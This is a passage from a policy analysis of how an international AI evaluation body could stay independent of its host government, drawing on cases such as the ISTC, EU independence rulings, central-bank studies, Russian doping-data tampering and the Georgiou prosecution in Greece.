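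Meadows (1987), a scientist who had worked with IIASA's researchers, called the spying charge laughable in a newspaper column and blamed ideology. McDonald, who worked at the institute, reports that people who knew the classified record disagreed about the charge. No charter could have settled the question, because the evidence was secret and the decision belonged to the president. Full government funding resumed only in 1992, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis*.

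An AI evaluation body could copy the membership rule by having universities, academies or testing institutes as its members. If a hostile government then stopped paying, its country's experts could remain on the board. But the American Academy had to replace only money and goodwill, and an AI evaluation body might also have to replace access to unreleased models.

### When the host leaves

Russia signed the Moscow centre's founding agreement in November 1992, but the new Russian parliament was not prepared to ratify it, so the parties used a protocol to apply it temporarily. The centre had been operating on this basis for 18 years when Schweitzer (2012), its first executive director, wrote about it.

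The centre was popular for a time. It received more than $1 billion in international contributions, its annual budget had passed $70 million by 2001, and more than 30,000 former weapons scientists took part. But American congressional investigators concluded that the money had helped Russian weapons institutes recruit young scientists and stay in business, according to The Moscow Times (2011).

In August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal. Officials had been arguing since 2006 that the centre had done its job and that a recovered Russia could handle its own security problems. Schweitzer thinks the decisive factor was probably the lack of a champion inside the government. The centre's patron, the nuclear corporation Rosatom, had turned to more profitable business. This fits the theory that a host keeps such a bargain only while it needs what the outsiders provide.

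Russia's exit took nearly five years, and it kept a good deal of control in the meantime. ISTC's *Statement of the 52nd Governing Board* records that Russia told the board that Russian projects with funding decisions from before Medvedev's order would go ahead only if Rosatom's export committee approved them. An AI evaluation body in the same position might suddenly need an export licence for every pending test.

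The centre's executive director told The Astana Times that Kazakhstan offered to host it after hearing that Russia was leaving (*ISTC to be Headquartered at Nazarbayev University in 2015*). The Moscow office closed in July 2015. The centre continued from Astana with its funders and remaining member states, but without the Russian laboratories that had been the main reason for creating it. An AI evaluation body might move more easily because its tests do not depend on local laboratories, but its staff would have to be willing to go and the developers would have to trust the new host.

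The 2015 treaty's procedure for choosing another host begins when Kazakhstan gives written notice that it no longer wants the role. The board must then accept a volunteer by consensus. This would help if a host wanted to leave, as Russia did, but it is almost useless if a host interferes and wants the centre to stay. Supervisors of an AI evaluation body would need the power to move the body without the host's consent.

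Any party to the ISTC treaty can leave with six months' notice, compared with 24 months in Trieste. Two years would be long enough to find new premises and finish current tests. Funders can leave too. In January 2026 the United States announced it would leave the Moscow centre's sister organisation in Ukraine, one of 66 international organisations it was leaving. US representatives had taken part in a board meeting only four months earlier, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center*.

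### Three European rulings on independence

None of these centres had a court that could make a host comply. Under the ISTC treaty, for instance, disputes go to consultation, and arbitration is possible only if all the parties concerned agree. In the European Union, by contrast, the European Commission can sue a member state in the Court of Justice, and a state that ignores the judgment risks fines.

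The Court has used this power to protect national data-protection authorities, which check whether companies and governments handle personal information lawfully. A 1995 directive required these authorities to act "with complete independence", and the Court interpreted that phrase in three rulings.

Commission v Germany (C-518/07, 2010) concerned German state governments' scrutiny of the authorities that supervised private companies. Germany argued that the directive required the authorities to be independent only from the companies. It said that government scrutiny merely ensured that the authorities obeyed the law, and that democracy required such scrutiny.

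The Court disagreed. It gave weight to the word "complete" and concluded that the authorities had to be free from any outside influence, direct or indirect, including the government's. A government might go easy on a company because it is the company's business partner, wants access to its data for tax or police purposes, or wants to protect an important local employer. The risk of political influence was enough for the Court, even without proof of interference, because an authority might adjust its decisions in advance to please its overseers. The Court saw no conflict with democracy, since parliaments could still appoint the authorities' leaders, define their powers and demand reports, and courts could review their decisions.

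Commission v Austria (C-614/10, 2012) was about staff and premises. By law, the members of Austria's data-protection commission took no instructions. But the member who ran its daily business was a federal official whose superior could influence his career. The commission's office was part of the Federal Chancellery, which also supplied the staff, and the chancellor had a right to information about every aspect of the commission's work.

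The Court found that freedom from instructions was necessary but not sufficient. An official who hopes for promotion may try to please the person who assesses him. The commission's staff worked for the Chancellery, which was among the bodies the commission was supposed to supervise. The chancellor's right to information was so broad that it could expose the commission to indirect pressure. The Court did not require a separate budget, so an authority could appear in a ministry's accounts, provided that the arrangements for staff and equipment left it completely independent.

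Britain's AI Security Institute would probably fail this test because it is part of a government department. EU law does not bind Britain, and the rulings are about data protection, not AI. But they show how an experienced court thinks about shared staff, and the reasoning does not depend on anything specific to data protection.

Commission v Hungary (C-288/12, 2014) concerned a change of institution. András Jóri began a six-year term as Hungary's data-protection commissioner in September 2008. A new constitution replaced his office with a new authority from January 2012, and Hungary ended his term more than two and a half years early. Hungary argued that it was free to reorganise its institutions.

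The Court accepted that a state may change its institutional model, but ruled that it may not use the change to cut a commissioner's term short. If a government could do so, every commissioner would work under the threat of early dismissal and might give in to political pressure. Hungary could have let Jóri finish his term, either in the old office or at the head of the new authority.

Hungary lost the case, but the judgment came 27 months after Jóri's removal, and his successor, Attila Péterfalvi, stayed in office. The Court can act faster if the Commission asks for an interim order. In 2018 the Court ordered Poland to suspend a law that forced senior judges into early retirement, and Poland let them go back to work before the final ruling. A host agreement for an AI evaluation body could similarly keep a dismissed director in post until a panel had ruled on the dismissal.

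### The EU AI Act

Article 70 of the AI Act requires each member state to have authorities that enforce the Act and exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". States must also give them adequate money, staff and infrastructure, and report on these resources to the Commission every two years.

This is weaker than the data-protection rule. It omits the word "complete", so a government could revive Germany's argument that independence means independence from the companies. Article 70 also lacks the detailed safeguards in the EU's current data-protection regulation, which include giving the authority its own staff and a separate public budget, and protecting its members from dismissal unless they commit serious misconduct or no longer qualify for the job. The Act is stricter about some sensitive uses of AI, such as policing and border control, for which Article 74 requires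 states to use either their data-protection authorities or bodies that meet similar conditions of independence.

The national authorities also mainly enforce the rules for AI products on their own markets. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, the kind that institutes such as Britain's evaluate. Article 70 would therefore not automatically cover a national institute that evaluates such models but has no enforcement role.

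Article 84 is more relevant to external supervision. It instructs the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures" to test AI for national authorities and give independent technical advice. Their tasks come from an older EU product safety regulation, which lets the Commission designate a member state's public laboratory to test products for the whole Union. If the Commission did the same for AI, a laboratory in one member state would work for the authorities of the other 26, which would notice if its reports stopped.

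Article 84 has no deadline, and the Commission had not announced a designation by the end of 2025. The article also has no rules on who appoints a structure's director, how long its funding lasts or whether it may publish. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, mostly to postpone duties for high-risk systems and to give the AI Office more supervisory work. The proposal kept Article 70's independence requirement but did not add protection against dismissal or budget cuts.

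### What a government can still do

Precise clauses, such as a fixed term for the director, are easier to enforce than a general promise to respect the body's independence. They also give host government officials something to cite when a minister asks for a favour.

A determined host can often obey every clause and still get its way. It can take a year to grant visas to foreign testers, favour the most cautious of the acceptable candidates for director, or pass a general secrecy law that covers the body's work. European judges might find this indirect influence unlawful, but a treaty panel limited to listed breaches could not. Broad wording covers more of these tactics but is easier to dispute, so an agreement probably needs both broad and precise clauses, with automatic penalties only for the precise ones.

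Slow enforcement weakens even a good clause. More than two years passed between Hungary's breach and the judgment, and a host that only wanted to hold back a finding until it was out of date would need far less time.

Finally, the agreement does not bind foreign developers or their governments. If a developer's home government asked it to withhold a model, the testers might be able to sue under their contract with the developer, but they would still not have the model.

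## Statistical studies of independence and outside funding

If a host government can obey every clause of an agreement and still get what it wants, legal protection might make little difference. AI evaluation bodies are too few and too new for a statistical test, but researchers have measured how independent central banks, regulators and aid organisations are and how their funders affect them.

### Central-bank law and the turnover of governors

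Governments are often tempted to make the central bank print money to cover a deficit, much as the host of an AI institute might want a lenient report on a domestic company's model. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) examined central banks' protections against such pressure in up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989.

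"Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes" (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scores 16 legal features of central banks' charters from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent). For example, a governor's legal term scores 0.25 if it lasts four years, 0.5 if it lasts five and 1 if it lasts more than eight. The average of four features concerning the governor makes up 20% of the index, rules on who sets monetary policy 15%, the bank's stated objectives 15%, and limits on its lending to the government 50%.

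The part on the governor could be applied to the director of an AI evaluation body almost unchanged. A director would score 0 if they had no fixed term, one minister appointed them and could dismiss them at will, and they were allowed to hold another government post. The score would average 0.77 if the founding agreement instead provided a five-year term (0.5), appointment by a joint council of the body's board, the government and parliament (0.75), dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.83) and a ban on other government jobs (1).

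Cukierman and colleagues measured central banks' independence in practice by counting how often their governors changed. Rapid turnover suggests that governments are removing governors who resist them, or that governors don't stay long enough to resist. In Argentina, the legal term was four years, but governors traditionally offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and they lasted about 13 months on average.

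The legal index and the turnover rate were essentially uncorrelated across countries. The legal term of office and the decade together explained only about 7% of the variation in turnover. Charters in rich and developing countries were about equally protective on average, but more than half of the developing countries changed governors more often than any rich country did.

Legal independence for central banks was associated with lower inflation in rich countries, but not in developing ones. The limits on lending accounted for this association, and the rules on the governor, policy-making and objectives added nothing significant. A ban on a specific act may therefore work better than a careful appointments procedure. The nearest equivalent in AI evaluation might be a publication deadline. The comparison is loose, because a lending limit restrains inflation directly, whether or not the governor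 is independent.

The main weakness of the turnover measure is that low turnover does not always indicate independence, since an obedient governor can stay for decades. Iceland had the lowest turnover of the rich countries and the highest inflation. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because high inflation in one decade predicted more turnover in the next, and high turnover predicted more inflation. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* cites critics who add that countries wanting a stable economy may be more inclined to make their central banks independent.

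### Formal and actual independence of regulators

In *Shall the law set them free*, Hanretty and Koop (2012) studied 87 regulators of fields such as energy, medicines and financial markets in 17 Western European countries. They found that formal independence predicts actual independence, but only modestly.

Their index of formal independence uses 22 items from the regulators' statutes. A statistical model gives more weight to clauses that tend to accompany other protections. They had developed the model in *Measuring Regulators' Statutory Independence* (2011), using data on 175 regulators worldwide. The heaviest item, with a weight of 1.52, is whether the regulator's head may hold another public office. The source of funding has a weight of 0.13 and control of the budget 0.16. These weights are low because budget clauses are only weakly related to the rest of a statute, not because money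 is unimportant. An index like this could therefore give an AI institute a high score even if the finance ministry could halve its computing time.

To measure actual independence, Hanretty and Koop collected the tenures of 321 chief executives of regulators. Turnover is one divided by the average tenure in years. Vulnerability is the share of changes of government that are followed by a new chief executive within six months. They expressed each measure in standard deviations from its average, then subtracted the mean of the two from one, so an average regulator scores 1. If an agency's heads last two years on average and half of all new governments bring a new head within six months, its turnover and vulnerability are both 0.5, which is 2.6 and 2.9 standard deviations above average, respectively. Its score is about −1.8, close to the worst in the sample.

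An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence raised the score for actual independence by about 0.2, or a quarter of a standard deviation. A comparable improvement in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, had about twice that effect. In Greece, a new government replaced the financial regulator's entire board in 2004. For that regulator to become as independent as its German counterpart, it would need one of the strongest statutes in the sample, and Greece would need a rule of law as strong as Norway's. A parliament can rewrite a statute in a year, but nobody knows how to strengthen the rule of law that quickly.

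The result is fragile. The raw correlation between formal and actual independence is 0.03, and the link appears only after adjusting for differences such as the rule of law. A real link could be missing from the raw correlation if countries where politicians meddle more also write stronger statutes, but the finding still depends on choosing the right adjustments. When Hanretty and Koop extended the six-month window to nine or 12 months, formal independence narrowly missed even a lenient threshold for statistical significance.

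They also checked whether long-serving heads were simply obedient. Of the 26 who stayed at least 12 years, 18 led agencies where no change of government had brought a new head. The biographies of the others did not suggest subservience either. For example, Valfrid Paulsson of Sweden's environmental regulator successfully opposed his government's plan to dam a river.

The American AI centre had three heads between April and July 2026, so it would score very poorly on turnover, but the measure would treat Collin Burns's dismissal and Chris Fall's unexplained resignation the same way. Turnover is more informative over decades than over a few months.

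Hanretty and Koop also cite an earlier study by Maggetti that linked regulators' actual independence in ten Western European countries to membership of European networks. Foreign colleagues may therefore offer some protection even when they have no formal power over a regulator, although the link may also arise because independent regulators find it easier to join networks. If membership does protect independence, the international network of AI institutes could help its members in the same way.

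### IMF conditions on central-bank independence

A separate question is whether outsiders can persuade a government to grant independence in the first place. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial trouble and sometimes requires them to strengthen their central banks. *The role of IMF conditionality for central bank independence* (Kern, Reinsberg and Rau-Göhring, 2020) covers 124 countries from 1980 to 2012. It is the working-paper version of their 2019 article, *IMF conditionality and central bank independence*. The researchers searched the IMF's loan conditions for demands about central banks, such as rules on the governor's term or dismissal.

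Programmes with at least one such demand raised legal independence by up to 2.5 points on a 100-point index, compared with programmes without one. On Cukierman's original weights, a country gains 2.5 points by lengthening its governor's term from four years to six. IMF programmes as a whole had no clear effect, so the demands themselves seem to matter. The effect took time to appear, probably because parliaments have to pass the laws.

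The study measures only changes in law, so it shows that outsiders can get protective clauses enacted but not that governments then respect them. A finance minister could push the required act through parliament, collect the loan and still press the central bank governor before every interest-rate decision. Reinsberg, Kern and Rau-Göhring reported in a 2021 blog post for the London School of Economics that political pressure on monetary policy also eases after such programmes. That finding is much more relevant to a supervisor of an AI institute, but it comes from the same team and needs independent confirmation.

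The timing of outside funding can also matter. Ecuador's $4.2 billion IMF programme in 2019 included central-bank reform, but the government never carried it out, according to *Democratic deficit* (2021), an article by the Bretton Woods Project, which campaigns on the IMF and World Bank. The IMF then made the reform one of two steps Ecuador had to take before receiving money under a later arrangement, and Ecuador passed the reform into law. Supervisors of an AI evaluation body could likewise refuse to pay until the host has enacted the director's protections.

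The estimated effect was larger around financial crises, when governments badly need credit and investors' confidence. Countries that now have large AI institutes rarely need a supervisor's money that badly.

### How selection bias can mislead

Governments do not receive outside conditions at random. If those that accept them differ from those that refuse, comparing the two groups mixes the effect of the conditions with existing differences. This selection bias can make outside supervision look better or worse than it is.

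In a hypothetical group of 100 states with AI institutes, half have restrained governments, which without outside supervision would interfere with 10% of damaging reports. The other half have meddling governments, which would interfere with 60%. Fifty of the 100 states accept outside supervision and 50 refuse.

| States that accept | True effect of supervision | Interference where accepted | Interference where refused |
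|---|---|---|---|
| 40 restrained, 10 meddling | None | 20% | 50% |
| 10 restrained, 40 meddling | Halves interference | 25% | 20% |

In the first row, supervision has no effect. The states that accept it interfere with only 20% of reports, because (40 × 10% + 10 × 60%) ÷ 50 = 20%, and a careless researcher would credit supervision for the lower rate. In the second row, supervision halves interference wherever it applies but appears to increase it. Comparing restrained states only with other restrained states would give the right answer in both cases, but researchers cannot directly observe which governments are restrained.

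IMF lending looks more like the second row. Reinsberg, Kern and Rau-Göhring (2021), in *Transforming 'sympathetic interlocutors' into veto players*, found that central-bank conditions go mainly to countries with fewer checks on the government and less independent central banks. Kern and colleagues argue that their estimate is therefore more likely to be too low. But it could also be too high, because some governments already want the reform and use the IMF to overcome opponents at home. Kern and colleagues describe South Korea's government as already determined to make the central bank independent before the IMF arrived. Such a country might have changed its law anyway.

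One remedy is an instrument, something that changes who receives a condition but does not otherwise affect the outcome. A lottery would be ideal. Kern and colleagues use the amount of money the IMF has available to predict which countries enter programmes, and the total number of conditions in a loan to predict whether any of them concern the central bank. This second approach gives an effect of about 3.5 points, but the instrument is questionable. A government that accepts dozens of conditions is probably desperate, and desperation could lead it to reform its central bank for other reasons, such as calming investors.

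The first externally supervised AI institutes would more likely resemble the first row of the table. Rich governments can easily refuse supervision, so those that accept it might be the ones that had little intention of interfering anyway. A clean record over the first five years would then be weak evidence that the supervision worked.

### Autonomy and performance in international organisations

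An evaluation body that is independent of its host government may still have several other governments trying to direct it. *Beyond Institutional Design* (Lall, 2017) argues that member governments are the main obstacle to good performance in international organisations, because they use these organisations for narrow national purposes. The rival view is that international officials pursue their own interests and need tighter control.

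Lall compared 53 organisations. He measured performance with ratings from five donor governments (Australia, Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden) and drew on an online survey of officials at all the organisations. The evidence supported his argument that organisations perform better when governments leave them alone in practice, which formal rules cannot guarantee. For example, the World Food Programme and the Food and Agriculture Organization both work on food security and have similar memberships, governing bodies and staff numbers, but Britain and Australia rated the World Food Programme among the best performers and the Food and Agriculture Organization among the worst.

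Lall attributes practical autonomy to alliances with groups outside national governments and to work that is technically hard to follow. AI testing is technical, but a host with strong intelligence agencies can find its own experts. Universities and foreign testing institutes would be safer allies than AI developers, because support from developers would make the evaluation body dependent on them.

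Reverse causation is again a problem, since governments may give more freedom to organisations that already perform well. The donors that issued the ratings are among the governments whose influence Lall wants to assess. He defines performance as meeting goals, controlling costs and responding to those affected. An organisation that delivers food efficiently may still not publish a finding that a powerful member wants to suppress.

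### The cost of earmarked money

Funders can keep control by earmarking money for a particular purpose. Earmarked money rose from almost nothing in 1990 to more than half of development organisations' resources in 2020. Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023), in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, studied how earmarking affected 7,571 projects at the World Bank and four other organisations.

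World Bank evaluators rate the bank's own work on each project from 1 to 6. Projects with earmarked money scored only 0.06 lower on average than comparable projects without it, as if six projects in every hundred had dropped one grade. But in a sample of about 3,000 of the bank's projects, those with earmarked money cost around 1.5 times as much to supervise. Heinzel and colleagues attribute both results to the time staff spend raising money, managing donors and writing reports for them.

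The performance result is the weaker of the two. When the researchers tested each of the five organisations separately, it was statistically significant at only two, and they found no such effect on whether projects achieved their objectives. Donors may also earmark money for favourite projects that would have gone badly anyway. The researchers tried to correct for this using differences in how often donors earmark money for different types of loan.

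Follow-up studies have covered the UN Development Programme and food and agriculture agencies, according to a publication list from the University of Glasgow's *School of Social & Political Sciences*. Another, by Heinzel and Reinsberg, found that earmarked World Bank projects also had smaller effects on development. But this work comes largely from the same group of researchers, so it is less reassuring than replication by others would be. A 2019 study by Honig found that projects in fragile states tended to do better when field staff had more autonomy, according to Reinsberg and Siauwijaya (2023), in *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations*.

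The extra paperwork from earmarking would probably burden a small AI institute more than it burdens the World Bank. If five governments each wanted their own accounts and progress reports, the engineers who run the tests might have to write them. A funder could also use earmarking to narrow the institute's remit, for example by paying only for tests of biological risks. The American and British governments have already narrowed the remits of their own institutes. A common budget with one set of accounts would avoid most of these problems.

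### How far the results apply to AI testing

The gap between law and practice is probably the finding that applies best to AI evaluation bodies, because informal pressure works in much the same way on a bank governor and a laboratory director. The sizes of the effects don't transfer, so a longer term for the director of an AI institute can't be expected to have the same effect it had for energy regulators in Western Europe.

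Central banks also have a protection that AI institutes lack. Investors watch them constantly and can punish a government within hours. Kern and colleagues note that Turkey's lira lost almost 20% of its value after President Erdoğan threatened the central bank's independence in 2018. Markets don't react when a minister asks an AI institute to soften a paragraph on cyberattacks. Foreign regulators could refuse to accept the institute's results, but they would first have to learn of the change. That is harder than tracking inflation, which is published every month, because the original test report may never be seen outside the institute.

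None of the 16 features in Cukierman's index or the 22 in Hanretty and Koop's resembles model access, so an AI evaluation body could get a perfect score for legal independence and still have no unreleased models to test. Secrecy makes a loss of access harder to detect, because the director may be unable to explain what the institute was testing without breaking its agreement with the developer.

Supervisors could collect better evidence than turnover rates by recording when each test ended, when its report came out, which models the institute requested but did not get, and which planned tests it dropped. A dozen institutes would still be far too few for statistical studies like these, but supervisors could at least look into unusual delays, such as a report that took eight months when the others took six weeks.

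## Case histories: anti-doping tests in Russia and official statistics in Greece

The histories of Russia's anti-doping agency and Greece's statistical authority are more useful than staff turnover and similar figures for understanding how a government alters a finding and how outsiders catch it. Foreign organisations supervised both closely, and powerful people at home disliked the results. In Russia, somebody altered the laboratory records that the supervisors had asked for. In Greece, the figures stayed accurate, but prosecutors pursued the official who had produced them. Both cases are well documented because they went badly wrong, so they are a better guide to how interference works than to how common it is.

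### How Moscow's laboratory made positive tests disappear

A national anti-doping agency collects urine and blood from athletes, and an accredited laboratory tests the samples. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), a private Swiss foundation that governments and the Olympic movement fund jointly, checks that both follow a common code. If WADA finds a national agency non-compliant, the country's athletes may have to compete without their flag.

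In November 2015 a WADA commission reported that Russia's anti-doping agency, RUSADA, had warned athletes about tests in advance. It also found that the director of the Moscow laboratory, Grigory Rodchenkov, had destroyed more than 1,400 samples shortly before an audit. WADA declared RUSADA non-compliant that month. Rodchenkov left for the United States and in May 2016 described a much larger scheme to the New York Times. A week later WADA appointed the Canadian law professor Richard McLaren to investigate, according to a later ruling by the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne.

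McLaren concluded in July 2016 that Russia's sports ministry had directed and overseen the falsification of results. The scheme ran from at least 2011 to 2015, according to WADA's *Legal Note on the CAS Award* (2021). When a first test pointed to a banned drug, the laboratory informed the ministry before reporting anything. If the ministry wanted to protect the athlete, the laboratory recorded the sample as clean.

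This method would not work at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, because foreign specialists worked in the laboratory. Instead, Russian agents opened supposedly tamper-proof bottles at night and replaced the urine with clean urine that the athletes had provided earlier. The foreign specialists then watched properly conducted tests of the swapped urine. McLaren's team later found scratches inside bottle caps, and some samples contained more salt than a human body could produce.

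### Foreign supervision of RUSADA

After the 2015 finding, the British agency UK Anti-Doping took charge of testing in Russia. In June 2016 WADA reported that armed security officers had threatened testers with expulsion when they tried to reach athletes in closed cities.

Two foreign experts also joined RUSADA in Moscow in 2016 to help rebuild it and keep outsiders from interfering. In June 2017 WADA let the agency plan tests again under the supervision of these experts and the British. A new director general, Yury Ganus, took over that August.

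Russia still refused to meet WADA's remaining demands, which included access to the Moscow laboratory's records and stored samples. But WADA reinstated RUSADA in September 2018, on condition that Russia hand over authentic data by the end of the year. Many athletes objected that WADA had given up its main means of pressure before it had the data. WADA had waited almost three years, though, and the condition at least set a date after which it could impose a new penalty.

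By then RUSADA's staff and procedures had improved a great deal, but the foreign experts had no authority over the laboratory's computers because Russian criminal investigators had sealed the premises. RUSADA (2021) insisted that it had never had access to the laboratory's data. This is plausible, and it exposes a gap in the reform, since WADA had put its people inside the agency that collected new samples while the state controlled the building that held the evidence about old ones.

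### How WADA detected the alteration

WADA wanted the laboratory's information management system, a database with an entry for every sample and test result. It also wanted the raw files from the instruments that had analysed the samples. A database entry may record a suspected steroid, but the raw measurements are much better evidence against an athlete who denies taking it.

Russian officials turned WADA's team away in December 2018, saying its copying equipment lacked Russian certification. The team returned in January 2019 and copied the data. According to WADA, the Russian authorities manipulated the data before and during the copying.

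They apparently had not allowed for WADA already having a copy of the database. A whistleblower had supplied a 2015 version, as WADA publicly announced in November 2017. WADA's investigators compared the two versions entry by entry and found that hundreds of suspicious results in the older one were missing from the newer one. Some of the matching instrument files had also disappeared or changed.

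Forensic specialists also found that someone had deleted files from the computers in the weeks around the visit and had set one computer's clock back to make the changes look older. The 2019 version contained messages, absent from the earlier one, which suggested that Rodchenkov had extorted money from athletes. WADA concluded that someone had planted these messages.

The older copy contained the database but not the instrument files, so WADA could tell that a suspicious result had disappeared but could not always prove that the athlete had doped. The changes affected nearly half of the roughly 300 athletes whom WADA most wanted to investigate. Even so, by 2023 sports bodies had used the laboratory's data and stored samples to punish about 200 Russian athletes.

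Without the whistleblower, the altered clock and deleted files might still have aroused suspicion, but WADA would have known much less about what was missing. RUSADA's board mattered for other things, such as who ran the agency, but even a different board could not have restored the files. In this dispute, the party holding the only complete set of records could decide what everyone else would see, and a single outside copy took away much of that power.

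The copy reached WADA largely by luck. An AI evaluation body could instead send its test records abroad at the end of each working day, before anyone can know which results will cause trouble.

### The sanction and its reduction on appeal

In December 2019 WADA proposed four years of sanctions that would bar Russia from competing as a country at the Olympics or world championships, though athletes who met certain conditions could take part as neutrals.

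On 17 December 2020, CAS found RUSADA non-compliant for its "failure to procure" authentic data for WADA and set the sanctions at two years instead of four. The judges cited proportionality and the need to encourage a new generation of Russian athletes to compete clean. RUSADA also had to pay WADA 10% of its 2019 income or $100,000, whichever was lower.

RUSADA (2021) called the finding of manipulation one-sided and insufficiently proven, but announced that it would not appeal. Its complaint about responsibility is harder to dismiss, because the court held it responsible for data that other Russian authorities had. The court also ordered RUSADA to do "everything possible" to find the originals. The agency's acting director replied that it had no jurisdiction over the laboratory's data, according to Inside the Games.

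WADA has reason to hold the national agency responsible, because it has no direct power over a ministry or a police force. If it accepted "another office did it" as an excuse, a government could always avoid the penalty by having another office tamper with the data. But the officials who altered the data paid none of the fine, while athletes and RUSADA's reformed staff bore much of the penalty. The supervisors of an AI evaluation body would face the same difficulty if a security service deleted its test records. They would do better to sign an agreement with the host government as a whole, which would then have to provide the records whichever office held them.

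### The dismissal of Yury Ganus

Ganus had publicly accepted that the laboratory's data had changed and had appealed to President Vladimir Putin for help. In August 2020 the Russian Olympic and Paralympic Committees, which had founded RUSADA, dismissed him as its head. They cited financial irregularities, which he denied. WADA expressed serious concern but could not keep him in the post. He was no longer running the agency when CAS heard the data case about two months later.

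It is unclear how much his criticism contributed to the decision. The financial complaints came from an audit, and they could have been valid even though he was outspoken. A neutral panel with access to the accounts could have settled the question, but none existed. European judges have put legal limits on ending an official's term early, but no comparable limits applied here.

### RUSADA in 2026

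The sanctions imposed by CAS expired in December 2022, but RUSADA has not regained full status. In September 2023 WADA's executive committee kept it non-compliant because Russian law did not match the anti-doping code, according to RIA Novosti's *Дегтярев рассказал, когда WADA полностью восстановит РУСАДА* (2026). That dispute also went to CAS. The two sides paused the case in autumn 2025, and WADA had resumed it by March 2026, according to Sport Mail's *Дегтярев рассказал, когда ждет визита экспертов WADA в Россию* (2026).

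Russia changed the law in June 2026, and the case ended after the parties settled the legal costs. The sports minister, Mikhail Degtyarev, hoped for reinstatement that autumn. But in late November, WADA's president, Witold Bańka, insisted on an audit to confirm that RUSADA worked without political interference. He said WADA had very little trust in the agency, according to the Russian newspaper Sport Express. WADA had not set a date for the audit visit, citing the war and drone attacks on Moscow.

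Degtyarev is both a minister and the head of the Russian Olympic Committee, one of the two organisations that dismissed Ganus as RUSADA's director. That is a good reason for the audit to look beyond RUSADA's offices.

Other sports authorities have moved faster. The International Olympic Committee provisionally lifted its ban on the Russian and Belarusian Olympic committees in July (Garvey, 2026, *Where Can Russian Athletes Compete After the IOC’s Provisional Ban Lift?*). The causes of that ban were separate from the laboratory data, but lifting it reduces what Russia can gain from satisfying WADA.

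WADA also depends on money from the governments it supervises. In November it was worried about unpaid contributions from Russia and the United States, according to Moskva 24's *WADA выразило обеспокоенность из-за неуплаты взносов Россией и США* (2026). Russia's share for 2026 is about $1.4 million. Sport Express blames banking sanctions for the delay.

### Greece's new statistical authority

In October 2009 a new Greek government announced that the year's budget deficit, the gap between public spending and revenue, would be about 12.5% of gross domestic product (GDP), up from a previous estimate of 3.7%. The European Commission investigated and in January 2010 reported political interference and poor methods in Greece's official statistics.

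Greece needed emergency loans, and its creditors wanted reliable statistics. In March 2010 the Greek parliament passed a law replacing the finance ministry's statistical office with an independent authority, ELSTAT. Andreas Georgiou, a Greek statistician from the IMF, became its first president that August.

In November Georgiou reported a deficit of 15.4% of GDP for 2009, up from the 13.6% that Greece had reported in April. Part of the increase came from applying EU rules that required ELSTAT to count some loss-making public companies as part of the government.

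Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, can publish a country's figures with a formal reservation if it doubts them. It had attached reservations to earlier Greek figures but accepted Georgiou's without one, and his figures became the basis for Greece's loan programmes.

Eurostat's approval would not persuade someone who thought the EU wanted a large deficit to justify austerity. Zoe Georganta, a former ELSTAT board member, accused Georgiou of acting in concert with Eurostat to misrepresent the figures, according to Greek Reporter. But Greece's borrowing supports Georgiou. *The Georgiou case is still ongoing*, a 2021 opinion piece in eKathimerini, points out that the deficit matched the net amount Greece had borrowed on the markets in the same year. Deficits and borrowing can differ for technical reasons, but anyone who claims that billions of euros of the deficit were invented must explain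 where the borrowed money went. Greece's lenders had their own records of the loans, which no Greek ministry could change.

### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

Greek prosecutors opened an investigation in September 2011. Over the next 15 years Georgiou faced three main accusations, which moved through the courts separately.

| Accusation | Decisions against him | Decisions for him |
|---|---|---|
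| Inflating the 2009 deficit | The Supreme Court overturned two decisions to drop the case | Appeals judges dropped it in 2015, 2017 and finally 2019 |
| Breach of duty, for not letting ELSTAT's board vote on the figures | Conviction in 2017, upheld in 2018 | Acquittal in 2016; annulment of the conviction in 2026 |
| Slander of a former colleague | Decision in 2017, upheld in 2021 | Annulment by the Supreme Court in 2023 |

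The first accusation could have led to life imprisonment because prosecutors alleged enormous damage to the state. An investigation also named Eurostat and IMF officials, according to the American Statistical Association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece's Georgiou* (2021).

The breach-of-duty case is the most relevant to the design of an AI evaluation body. Georgiou had sent the revised figures to Eurostat without first asking ELSTAT's board to approve them. Three judges unanimously acquitted him in December 2016, but the appeals court retried him and gave him a two-year suspended sentence in August 2017. The European code of practice for statistics makes the head of a statistical office solely responsible for deciding what to publish. A board that could vote on a deficit figure could choose a smaller one, and a board that could vote on an AI model's test results could similarly choose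 more favorable ones.

In the slander case, Georgiou had defended his figures against criticism from the former head of the office's national accounts division. Greek law lets a court penalise a true statement if it damages someone's reputation, so being right about the statistics was not a complete defence.

Politicians had much to gain from blaming Georgiou. Xafa (2025) writes in *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* that the two parties that governed Greece for most of this period both found it convenient to argue that the loan programmes had caused the crisis. In December 2014 Alexis Tsipras, who became prime minister the next month, asked in a campaign speech why ELSTAT had "really" inflated the deficit. Xafa, a former member of the IMF's executive board, firmly supports Georgiou. It is also hard to prove that any minister directed a prosecutor, and the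 many acquittals suggest that Greek judges disagreed.

Meanwhile, the Greek government went on using his figures, as the International Statistical Institute, a professional association (ISI 2023), pointed out while the prosecutions were still under way. If the government had believed the figures were falsified, it would presumably have corrected them.

### The Strasbourg judgment and the annulment

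Georgiou took the breach-of-duty conviction to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled for him in March 2023, though on narrower grounds than much of the celebration suggested. He had asked the Greek Supreme Court to seek the EU Court of Justice's view on the statistical code. *Case of Georgiou v. Greece* (2023) found that the Supreme Court had ignored this request without giving reasons, which made the proceedings unfair. The judgment called for Greece to reopen the case if he asked, but left the question of guilt to the Greek courts.

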